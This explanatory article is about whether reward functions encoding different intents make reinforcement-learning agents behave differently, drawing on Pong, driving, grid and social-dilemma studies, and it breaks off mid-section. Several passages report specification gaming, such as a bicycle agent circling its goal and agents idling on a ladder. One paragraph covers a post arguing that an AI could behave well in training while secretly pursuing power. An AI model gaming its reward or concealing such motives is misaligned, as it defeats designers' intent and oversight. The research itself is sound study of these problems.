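# Whether reward functions that encode different behavioural intents produce agents that behave differently in the same environment

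## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number after each step. The designer who writes this rule usually has a behavioural intent, such as making the agent cautious, aggressive or helpful to others. Researchers have trained agents with different reward functions in the same environment, such as a video game or driving simulator, to see whether the agents behave differently and whether the difference is the one the designer intended.

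In the video game *Pong*, two paddles, one at each side of the screen, hit a ball back and forth until one misses. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on this game under two reward functions. In the competitive version, the paddle that gets the ball past its opponent receives +1 and the other receives −1. In the cooperative version, both receive −1 whenever the ball goes out, and nothing earns a positive reward. The screen images, available moves and learning algorithm were the same in both versions. After training, each pair played ten games while the researchers counted events.

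| Mean ± spread over ten games | Competitive reward | Cooperative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle hits per point | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 654.66 ± 542.67 |
| Wall bounces per paddle hit | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |
| Frames before the next serve | 113.87 ± 40.30 | 393.34 ± 138.63 |

These counts are enough to tell the two pairs apart without knowing their rewards. The cooperative agents pass the ball straight across the screen and sometimes keep it in play almost indefinitely, which explains the very large spread in the first row. They also avoid serving. Serving needs a command from the agent, and the wait is about 400 frames because only an occasional random move restarts the game.

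The same kind of comparison matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend. Reward is one of the main tools for shaping the behaviour of trained systems, including language models, and its usefulness depends on how reliably changing the reward changes that behaviour.

### Policies, returns and seeds

At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image, and chooses an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a new observation, and the reward function supplies a number. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions, and π(a | o) is the probability that it takes action *a* when it observes *o*. An episode is one complete game or drive.

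Training tries to raise a long-run total and not the reward of the next step alone. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines this total, the return from time *t*, as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84, so the agent has a reason to hurry. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

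The formula also explains why the cooperative *Pong* agents put off serving. Their rewards are all 0 or −1, so playing can only lower their return, and discounting shrinks penalties that come later. At γ = 0.99, a loss 100 steps away counts as about −0.37 instead of −1. The designers wanted long rallies, but their reward function also gave the agents a reason not to play.

Chance affects training at several points. The *Pong* agents began by choosing every action at random and lowered the share of random actions to 5 per cent over the first million steps. A seed is the number that fixes such random choices, and a training run is one complete training of an agent from one seed. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026), which considers reinforcement learning as a model of variation among animals, describes how random action selection can make learning paths diverge and how early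 disturbances can become lasting individual habits. The resulting agents may perform equally well, since a single problem can have several optimal policies, as Murphy notes. Two agents that received the same reward may therefore behave differently, and any effect of the reward has to be distinguished from this ordinary variation.

### Intent, reward, behaviour and motive

Saying that someone "trained an aggressive agent" combines three claims: that the reward function encodes the designer's intent, that the agent learned the behaviour the function rewards, and that this behaviour reveals the agent's motive. Any one of these can be false even if the other two are true.

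The link from intent to reward rests on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. The wording goes back to Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it outright. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these conditions exclude a designer's refusal to rank some outcomes against each other or to place them on a common scale, so a reward function cannot express that refusal.

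Most failures of this link are more mundane. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, observe that an intent usually combines competing objectives, such as a robot's performance and its energy use, and that the common practice of combining them in a weighted sum gives brittle results. A plausible extra reward can also backfire. In one of Murphy's examples, a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

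Reward affects behaviour through training, and the change in behaviour need not be proportional to the change in reward. Tampuu and colleagues also varied the reward for scoring in steps from +1 to −1 and kept the reward for missing the ball at −1. Rallies averaged about seven hits at scoring rewards between +1 and +0.5. The average fell to 4.31 at a reward of 0, rose to 6.20 at −0.5, and jumped to 409.50 at −0.75. Some changes to a reward function cannot alter the best policy, because the old and new functions favour the same behaviour.

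DeepMind, an AI laboratory, had described these first two links in different terms. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini wrote the opening post of its safety research blog, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. According to Analytics India Magazine, DeepMind's scheme separates the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the blueprint for building the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does). The scheme does not list motive separately.

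Yet words like "selfish" and "helpful" usually describe motives. In cooperative *Pong*, each agent's own penalty is enough to explain the long rallies, even though they look like consideration for a partner. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues more generally that three different AIs could act alike during training. One wants reward for its own sake, another wants long-term power and behaves well to get it, and the third has only learned a mix of habits suited to its training tasks. After release, they could act very differently in situations with other opportunities. The post reports no experiments, but its point follows from logic alone. If several motives predict the same behaviour equally well, observing that behaviour cannot show which motive an agent has.

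### Behaviour as a number

A comparison needs something more exact than an impression that one agent "looks" bolder. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, whose title stands for behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning, define a behaviour measure as any function

$$m: \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

that takes a policy from the set Π of possible policies and returns a real number. The larger the number, the more strongly the policy exhibits the behaviour. They want the definition to capture a tendency and not a single incident: it concerns the actions an agent tends to choose, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees and applies to a limited range of situations.

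Tailgating is one of their examples:

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D_{\text{close}}}\left[1 - \pi(\text{SLOWER} \mid o)\right]$$

D_close is a fixed collection of observations in which the car ahead is near. A policy's tailgating score is the average, over these observations, of 1 minus the probability that the policy slows down. For example, if D_close holds three observations and a policy slows down in them with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its score is the average of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, which is 0.4. Scores range from 0, for a policy that always slows down, to 1, for one that never does.

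Rachum and colleagues use only the probabilities of actions, not consequences such as crashes. Their measures therefore need no new simulation and avoid the noise one would add. Most experimenters instead run the policy for many episodes and count overtakes, collisions or paddle hits. The average count also assigns one number to each policy in a given environment, so it is a behaviour measure too.

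Both methods have weaknesses. Counts vary from episode to episode. A fixed set of observations may suit one agent better than another. For example, if it tests whether a driver changes lane 20 metres behind another car, an agent that overtakes just as often but moves out at 10 metres will get a misleadingly low score. A policy may also choose nonsensical actions in situations it never reaches. Rachum and colleagues raise both of these problems, which matter when agents with different rewards have learned to spend their time in different places.

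### Rewarded and independent measures

Some behaviour measures appear in the reward function and some do not. The driving simulator that Rachum and colleagues use gives the agent, at each step,

$$r_t = -1 \cdot \text{collision} + 0.4 \cdot \text{speed} + 0.1 \cdot \text{lane}$$

where speed and lane run from 0 to 1 and the rightmost lane counts as 1. Collisions, speed and lane position are rewarded measures under this rule, since the function itself pays for them or penalises them. The tailgating score is an independent measure, because no term mentions the distance to the car ahead. In a comparison of two agents, a measure is independent only if it is missing from both reward functions.

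Suppose a designer doubles the weight on speed and the new agent drives faster. This confirms that training worked, but it is little evidence that the agent has become "aggressive" in any wider sense, because it may drive faster on empty road and otherwise behave exactly as before. If it also follows more closely and cuts in more often, though the reward function doesn't directly reward either, "aggressive" starts to describe more than the increase in speed.

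An independent measure can still be closely related to the reward. Neither *Pong* reward function includes serving time, but serving exposes the cooperative agents to their penalty. The difference in serving times is better evidence of a changed style of play than rally length, which the cooperative penalty targets almost directly, but it is still a by-product of the same incentive.

### Four tests for a behavioural difference

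A claim that two reward functions produce different behaviour is stronger for each of four tests it passes. The difference should be distinct and stable, appear in a measure other than the reward, and persist in situations the agents did not encounter in training.

A difference in behaviour is distinct if it exceeds the variation between training runs that share a reward function. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, show how easily a comparison can fail this test. They trained a language model to decide when to speak in a group conversation and when to stay silent. One reward function rewarded only correct decisions. The other added a 30 per cent bonus when a correct decision also depended on the reasoning the model had written beforehand. They measured this dependence by how much more often the decision changed when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler than when they kept only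 its first half.

Three runs with the plain reward scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and three with the bonus scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Comparing only the second run of each would have suggested a large effect of the bonus, and comparing only the third would have suggested the reverse. The result within each run was statistically significant, so using many test questions would not have exposed this variation between runs. This is one model on one task, but the measure was close to what the bonus rewarded, so an effect should have been easiest to find there. The *Pong* figures also don't show whether a difference would persist across training runs, because their spread comes from repeated games, not repeated training. How many seeds a comparison needs, and how to analyse them, is a separate statistical question.

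Stability concerns whether the behaviour recurs from run to run and lasts. In an example run that Rachum and colleagues describe, the driving agent spent the first million steps learning to slow down and keep to the right, and by four million steps its survival rate had risen from 0.04 to 0.85. An observer who stopped the run at that point would have called the agent cautious. Under the same reward function, it then learned to speed up and accepted more collisions, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalties.

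Agents pass the test of measurability only if they differ on at least one independent measure, for the reasons given in the speed example. If they differ only in the quantity that the reward function rewards, this shows little more than that they can be trained.

A transfer test checks whether the difference persists in situations or environments absent from training. It is the test most relevant to motive, because agents that act alike in training may act differently elsewhere. Passing it does not establish a single motive, but it rules out explanations that predicted a change. In *Pong*, the test could pair a cooperatively trained paddle with a competitively trained one. If the cooperative paddle still sent the ball straight back, its style would not depend on a partner that does the same. If the style vanished, "cooperative" would describe the original pair under its training conditions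 and not either agent.

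## When changing the reward changes the best behaviour and when it does not

Two reward functions can assign quite different rewards and still make the same policy optimal, meaning best in expected return. An experimenter who trains one agent on each should expect the agents to differ no more than two agents trained on the same function with different random seeds. The experimenter can identify some of these cases before training by calculating which policies are optimal under each function.

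### Scaling and shaping

The simplest change that leaves the best behaviour the same is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. If all rewards double, the return of every policy doubles, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A negative multiplier reverses the ranking.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a less obvious one. Designers often add extra rewards to guide learning, for instance for progress towards a goal, and call this shaping. In potential-based shaping, the designer first gives every state *s* (a full description of the situation) a number Φ(s), its potential. A move from *s* to the next state *s′* then earns the extra reward

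$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Over three moves, the extra rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)]$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For *T* moves it leaves

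$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not affect. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states explicitly. Shaping then shifts the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best.

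A loop between two states shows how the bonuses cancel. Suppose γ is 0.9, state A has a potential of 0 and state B has a potential of 10. Moving from A to B gives a bonus of 9. Moving back gives a penalty of 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the round trip adds no net reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment without this safeguard, in which an agent steering a bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to a goal and learned to circle the goal indefinitely without ever completing the task. With a potential-based bonus, the penalty for moving away would have cancelled the reward for moving closer.

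The extra rewards around a loop need not be zero, though. If every state has a potential of −10 and the discount factor is 0.9, each move earns an extra +1, and an endless episode earns a discounted total of 10 extra whatever the agent does. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common description of the theorem on this point, noting that single steps around a loop may earn extra reward but no policy can raise its return by looping.

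Ng and colleagues also proved conversely that, for a designer who knows nothing about the environment, only positive scaling and potential-based shaping are sure to preserve the optimal policy. Any other addition changes the optimal policy in some environment. Researchers who try to extend the guarantee can lose it without noticing. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that in 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any extra reward into a potential-based one, and that in 2022 Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can alter the optimal policy.

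Shaping does affect how an agent learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms it has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is, so it can speed up or slow down learning depending on the quality of those estimates. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore looks for the reward that lets the agent learn fastest among those with the same best behaviour. Halfway through training, agents with equivalent rewards may act quite differently, and an experimenter who stops there could mistake a difference in learning speed for a difference in style.

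### A penalty with a threshold

Ng and colleagues proved the converse only for guarantees that hold in every environment. In any particular environment, many other changes to the reward also leave the best policy unchanged, including some that a designer would expect to change it.

Suppose an agent can reach its destination by two paths. The risky path takes 3 steps and carries a 10 per cent chance of an accident, for which the agent receives a penalty *c*. The safe path takes 5 steps. Each step costs 1, and there is no discounting. The expected returns are

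$$G_{\text{risky}} = -3 - 0.1c \qquad\qquad G_{\text{safe}} = -5$$

and they are equal when *c* is 20.

| Penalty *c* | Risky path | Safe path | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3.5 | −5 | risky |
| 15 | −4.5 | −5 | risky |
| 20 | −5 | −5 | either |
| 25 | −5.5 | −5 | safe |

A designer might choose a penalty of 5 for a bold agent and 15 for a more careful one, but the optimal agent takes the risky path every time under both. Penalties of 15 and 25 are just as far apart, yet with these the optimal agent always takes the risky path at 15 and never at 25. The length of rallies in *Pong* jumped in a similar way when researchers varied the reward for scoring. Penalties for driving agents can also reach a range where increasing them further changes little.

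The effect of the penalty depends on its size relative to the reward for each step. If the designer changes the step reward from −1 to −2, the penalty above which the safe path is better doubles from 20 to 40. Adding a constant to the reward for each step can also change which path is best, because the longer path collects it more often. Adding 1 to the original step reward makes it 0, and then even the smallest penalty makes the safe path better. In an endless task, the same addition would not change the best policy, because every policy would collect it forever.

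The number of degrees of caution an observer can see also depends on the available routes. With only two paths, no intermediate behaviour is possible. If a third path is added with 4 steps and a 4 per cent chance of an accident, the risky path is best up to a penalty of about 16.7, the new path from there to 25, and the safe path above that.

The best behaviour also depends on the probabilities. If the risk on the short path rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the threshold falls to 10, and the penalties of 5 and 15 that gave identical behaviour before now give different behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example on a three-by-three grid. Its reward functions Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. If the agent is likely to slip, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour along the top row, where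 there is a penalty of 1, to avoid falling into a cell with a penalty of 4. An experimenter who tested only on the grid without slipping could wrongly conclude that the two functions were equivalent.

### Rewards that agree only in training

An agent starts in the middle of a five-cell corridor with a coin in the cell at the right end. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for reaching the coin, and another gives 1 for reaching the right end. As long as the coin stays there, both functions give the same reward on every move, so two training runs from the same seed, one with each function, would be identical.

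If the coin is moved to cell 1, the best policy under the first function walks left and the best policy under the second walks right. An agent trained with the coin in cell 5 might do either, and its reward function cannot explain which, because the two functions never differed during training. In a test with the coin in cell 4, an agent heading for the right end would pick up the coin on the way and could be mistaken for one seeking the coin. The CoinRun experiment, described in a later section, ran this kind of test in a video game.

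Gleave and colleagues give a version with three destinations. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but a reward function learned from that user's data ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the place the user likes least.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a neural network that learned a different rule from the true reward function. The environment was a small grid, seen as an image, with one goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the network to predict these rewards, then checked which pixels affected its output. It had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible in the new image and 1 if none was. This rule gave the right answer during training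 because the agent hides the block when it stands on it. To confirm the finding, the researchers gave the network an image with no goal block, and it output a reward close to 1.

They then put goal blocks in both corners at once. When the agent reached one goal, the network's output fell to about 0 because the other block was still visible. Elsewhere the output was slightly negative. Agents trained on these distorted rewards still did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true ones, probably because reaching a goal remained the most rewarding thing to do. The researchers also described a change that would do harm, which is to add an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. The learned function would send the agent straight to that object, even though the true reward for touching it is 0.

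Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied the general problem. A reward function is partially identifiable if even unlimited data of a given kind would leave several candidates standing. For data on optimal behaviour, they worked out exactly how far the candidates can differ. A function R₂ has the same optimal actions as the original if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

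$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma \Psi(S')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every action *a*, with equality for the originally optimal actions and for no others. Here 𝔼 is the average over the possible next states S′, and Ψ(s) acts as the best return available from *s*. Optimal actions achieve it, and all other actions fall short by any amount at all. In the threshold example, the safe path falls short by 1.5 when the penalty is 5 and by 0.5 when it is 15. Nobody could recover that difference by watching an optimal agent.

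Moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, as long as the average reward for that action stays the same. For example, the risky path is worth −4 with either a 10 per cent chance of a penalty of 10 or a certain penalty of 1, because both penalties average 1. If the chance of an accident rises to 50 per cent, the path is worth −8 under the first rule, so the safe path becomes best, but it is still worth −4 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved the much stronger result that two reward functions that are equivalent in this way during training can differ without limit wherever the probabilities of the next state have changed. The proof relies on rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself.

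### Distances between reward functions

If equivalent rewards can look different, comparing their numbers directly is a poor guide. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, that ignores the harmless changes. Its first step removes potential-based shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state *s* when the action and the next state are drawn at random, and let m̄ be the average of m(s) over randomly drawn states. The cleaned-up reward for a move is then

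$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,[\,m(s') - \bar{m}\,]$$

If the designer has added a potential, its effect on the first term and its effect on the averages cancel. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up functions over a chosen collection of moves, which removes any difference in scale, and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Path and Cliff are 0.27 apart, even though they have the same best policy on a grid without slipping.

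Gleave and colleagues connected the distance to behaviour through regret. Take the policy that is best under reward function B and score it by reward function A. The regret is how far it falls below the best score possible under A, and it cannot exceed

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the typical size of the rewards in A, and K is larger the worse the chosen moves cover what the two best policies do. At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D is at least 1,600 times that typical size, so only very small distances give a useful guarantee.

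Although the bound keeps regret low when two rewards are close, rewards that are far apart need not produce high regret. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies have the same return and the regret is zero. Regret also measures lost reward, not differences in behaviour. At a penalty of 20, the risky and safe paths have equal returns, so an agent that always takes one has no regret relative to an agent that always takes the other, even though their behaviour is visibly different.

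In practice, EPIC distance predicted performance in a maze where an agent had to get round a wall. Gleave and colleagues trained agents from nine seeds on each of several learned reward functions and scored them by the true reward. Agents trained on a function at a distance of 0.036 from the true reward had an average return of −5.47, close to the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward itself. Those trained on a function at a distance of 0.572 averaged −27.3. The difference persisted after the researchers moved the wall.

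They also built a function, Mirage, to defeat the method. It was identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gave a higher reward than the goal. Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward when measured on the moves of a randomly acting agent, which seldom reached that spot, yet agents trained on it scored −30.4. The distance rose to 0.397 when the researchers also included an expert's moves, which went round the wall more often. Whether a small distance is reliable therefore depends on the moves used to measure it. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects to adding unusual moves, because EPIC then evaluates learned rewards on moves unlike those they were trained on, where their values are inaccurate.

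Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticised EPIC for giving no bound on regret relative to the full range of returns possible in the environment. Their alternative, Standardised Reward Comparison, accounts for the environment's probabilities. It removes shaping and the shifting of reward between outcomes, rescales the results and measures the distance between the two reward functions. This distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds worst-case regret from above and below, where the worst case is over all pairs of policies, not only optimal ones. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

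Even this tighter distance doesn't determine whether two optimal agents will differ. In the example with three paths, a policy that takes the risky path 60 per cent of the time and the safe path otherwise is better than the middle path at a penalty of 5 (−4.1 against −4.2) but worse at a penalty of 15 (−4.7 against −4.6). The two reward functions rank these policies differently, so by the STARC criterion the distance between them is above zero. Yet the best policy under both is still to take the risky path every time. The lower bound guarantees that the reward functions rank some pair of policies differently, but training may never produce either policy.

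### A small change with a large effect

The damage in Mirage depended on a deliberately planted trap. Marklund and colleagues show that a much more natural mistake, rewarding a step on the way to a goal as if it were the goal, can do as much damage. Their example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental state with a reward of −1, and a terminal state with a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. From the instrumental state it can stay or move on to the terminal state, which always returns it to the common state. Success is the average reward per step, without discounting.

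If M is 20 and ε is 1/15, an agent that always moves spends about 15 steps in the common state for each visit to the other two states, and averages about 1.12 per step. Suppose the designer values the instrumental state for where it leads and gives it a reward of *x* instead of −1. Staying there for ever then earns *x* per step and always moving earns (*x* + 20)/17, so staying is better once *x* exceeds 1.25.

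Setting the instrumental state's reward anywhere between −1 and 1.25 does not change the best policy. At 1.3, the best policy is to stay in that state permanently, which earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result in this environment. The change from −1 to 1.3 is small compared with the environment's largest reward, which is 20. Potential-based shaping would have avoided the problem because it adds reward for entering a promising state, subtracts reward for leaving it and, without discounting, adds nothing for staying there.

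The general theorem considers reward functions that mix the true reward with the value of each state, meaning the future reward an ideal agent could expect from there. For any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, the best policy under the mixed reward is the worst under the true one once M is large enough and ε small enough. This is possible because the agent can visit the highly rewarded state only rarely, and can stay as long as it likes in a state that gives little reward itself but has high value because of the rewards it can lead to.

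Such a mistake can also enter through data, where a designer might not notice it. People choosing between two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising position. A common method of learning rewards from these choices assumes that they reflect only what happened in the clip, so it assigns reward to the position itself. Marklund and colleagues point to agents trained on learned rewards in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agents could earn nothing more after completing the level, and they stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

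The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of mixing to be too strict for real cases. The *Montezuma's Revenge* agents fit the pattern informally. The example shows that a small error can be disastrous, but how likely that is depends on how often ordinary environments combine both features, which is an open question.

### Agents that fall short of the optimum

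These results all concern optimal policies or rankings of policies, but trained neural networks are rarely optimal. Skalse and colleagues make this point in their work on partial identifiability, and suggest that preserving the whole ranking may be wiser than preserving only the top of it, since a learning algorithm may not find the best policy.

The threshold example changes character for an agent that chooses better actions more often but not always. One standard model, which Skalse and colleagues also analyse, makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its advantage multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more consistently the agent picks the best action. For the choice between the two paths, this gives

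$$P(\text{risky}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(2 - 0.1c)}}$$

| Share of trips on the risky path | *c* = 5 | *c* = 15 | *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Imperfect agent, β = 1 | 82% | 62% | 38% |
| Same agent, all rewards doubled | 95% | 73% | 27% |

Penalties of 5 and 15 now produce visibly different behaviour, although the best policy is the same for both. Positive scaling, such as doubling every reward, also changes behaviour, because it changes the size of the gap between the paths relative to the agent's randomness. Potential-based shaping still has no effect on behaviour in this model, as Skalse and colleagues prove. Real training algorithms may not follow the formula, so the percentages show what could happen but do not predict what a given network will do.

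An agent's behaviour can depend as much on how it was trained as on the final reward function. In maze experiments by Gleave and colleagues, one method learned a reward function and a policy together from demonstrations. The policy scored −5.43 on the true reward, nearly as good as agents trained on that reward directly. New agents trained from scratch on the final learned reward function averaged −27.3. The researchers suggest that the learned rewards were sensible for the moves the first policy made but misleading for the different moves that new agents tried.

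If agents trained on two different reward functions behave the same, the functions may share a best policy, as they do at penalties of 5 and 15, or their best policies may differ and training may not have reached either one. In a small grid, a researcher can compute the best policies to see which explanation is right. That is usually impractical in a video game or driving simulator, so the researcher has to test a wide range of reward values and check whether behaviour is still changing when training stops.

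## Competitive, selfish and prosocial rewards in games with several agents

When several agents learn in the same game, each agent's return depends on what the others do. An agent may therefore behave differently because its own reward function changed, or because the other agents' rewards changed and they now act differently. Many experiments with competitive, selfish and prosocial rewards change every agent's reward at once, which makes these two effects hard to separate.

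### Nine rewards in *Pong*

Between competitive and cooperative *Pong*, Tampuu and colleagues changed only ρ, the reward for scoring.

| | Left player scores | Right player scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left player's reward | ρ | −1 |
| Right player's reward | −1 | ρ |

They trained a pair of agents at each of nine values of ρ and then had each pair play ten games.

| ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before the next serve |
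|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (competitive) | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.75 | 7.58 | 0.83 | 129 |
| +0.5 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| +0.25 | 4.49 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 (cooperative) | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

These three independent measures vary differently with ρ. Serving time rises as ρ falls towards zero and then stays at roughly 400 frames or more, so at zero and below all the pairs avoid serving, as the cooperative pair does. Above zero the agents serve, although two equally skilled players should expect an average reward of (ρ − 1)/2 per exchange, which is negative for every ρ below 1. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that serving may still be worthwhile when the opponent is badly placed. The agents may also serve because they overestimate their future rewards. In the competitive game,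 both agents predicted future rewards of about 0.5 in most situations, even though one player's gain is the other's loss.

Tampuu and colleagues treat wall bounces as a sign of aggressive play because they come from angled shots, which are harder to return. The measure falls steadily from 0.78 at ρ = 0 to 0.01 at ρ = −1. It shows no clear trend across the positive values of ρ, and its highest value is at +0.25, not +1. The measure is therefore useful for identifying a strongly cooperative pair, but not for ranking competitive pairs.

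Long rallies appear only when ρ is −0.75 or −1, even though keeping the ball in play forever would be best for both players at every negative ρ. An agent that expects the rally to end soon has a reason to attack, because the scorer receives ρ and the other player receives −1. The difference between scoring and missing is 0.75 at ρ = −0.25, 0.25 at ρ = −0.75, and zero at ρ = −1.

Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?*, a popular account by the same researchers, describes the transition from competition to cooperation as smooth. That description fits the change in wall bounces at reward values below zero much better than it fits the sudden jump in rally length. The jump comes from a technique in which both paddles move to the upper edge of the screen and send the ball straight across. At the edge, a random move can take a paddle in only one direction, and the agent corrects it on the next step.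 At a reward value of −0.75, the pair never found this technique in two of its ten test games.

Differences in reward size across values of ρ could have distorted the comparison, since a smaller reward gives a weaker training signal. In the journal version of the study, Tampuu and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards so that the sum of their absolute values was the same at every ρ.

### Winning by a single point

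Muszyński and Wang (2017), in *Happiness Pursuit*, also used *Pong*, but described their agents as having personalities, two of which they named with terms from Freud. The "id" agent received +1 for each point it scored and −1 for each point it lost. The "superego" agent had a more complicated reward, which was highest for taking turns to score and winning 11–10. An agent trained on one side of the screen played poorly on the other, so they trained a separate agent for each side with each reward, which produced four personalities from two reward functions.

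Each agent played 1,000 matches against the game's hand-coded opponent.

| Agent | Matches won | Average margin in points | Average superego reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Id, left | 100% | +9.99 | 2.48 |
| Id, right | 100% | +10.76 | 3.03 |
| Superego, left | 16% | −1.69 | 5.09 |
| Superego, right | 91% | +4.08 | 4.41 |

The two rewards clearly produced different margins. But the two superego agents also differed greatly from each other, and because there was only one training run per side, the side of the screen and chance are equally possible explanations for that difference.

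Each pairing of trained agents then played 100 matches. When the two superego agents met, the right-hand one won 97 per cent of the matches, by an average of 10.93 points to 3.50, although the reward had encouraged both to keep the score close. The closest contests were between an id agent and a superego agent, with average scores of 9.44–8.96 and 8.92–9.05. The superego agents' restraint against the hand-coded opponent did not carry over to their matches with each other. Muszyński and Wang suggest that the agents had adapted too closely to the hand-coded opponent. The researchers measured only scores and rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents also differed in an independent measure such as shot angle.

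### Envy and guilt in social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each individual gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if they all do. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. These are one player's payoffs in a typical version, and the other player's mirror them.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
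| Player defects | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the partner does, yet two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors only 1. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned it into a reward function for learning agents:

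$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

Here *rᵢ* is the agent's own reward and *N* is the number of players. The α term subtracts reward when others are ahead, and the β term subtracts reward when the agent is ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare these terms to envy and guilt.

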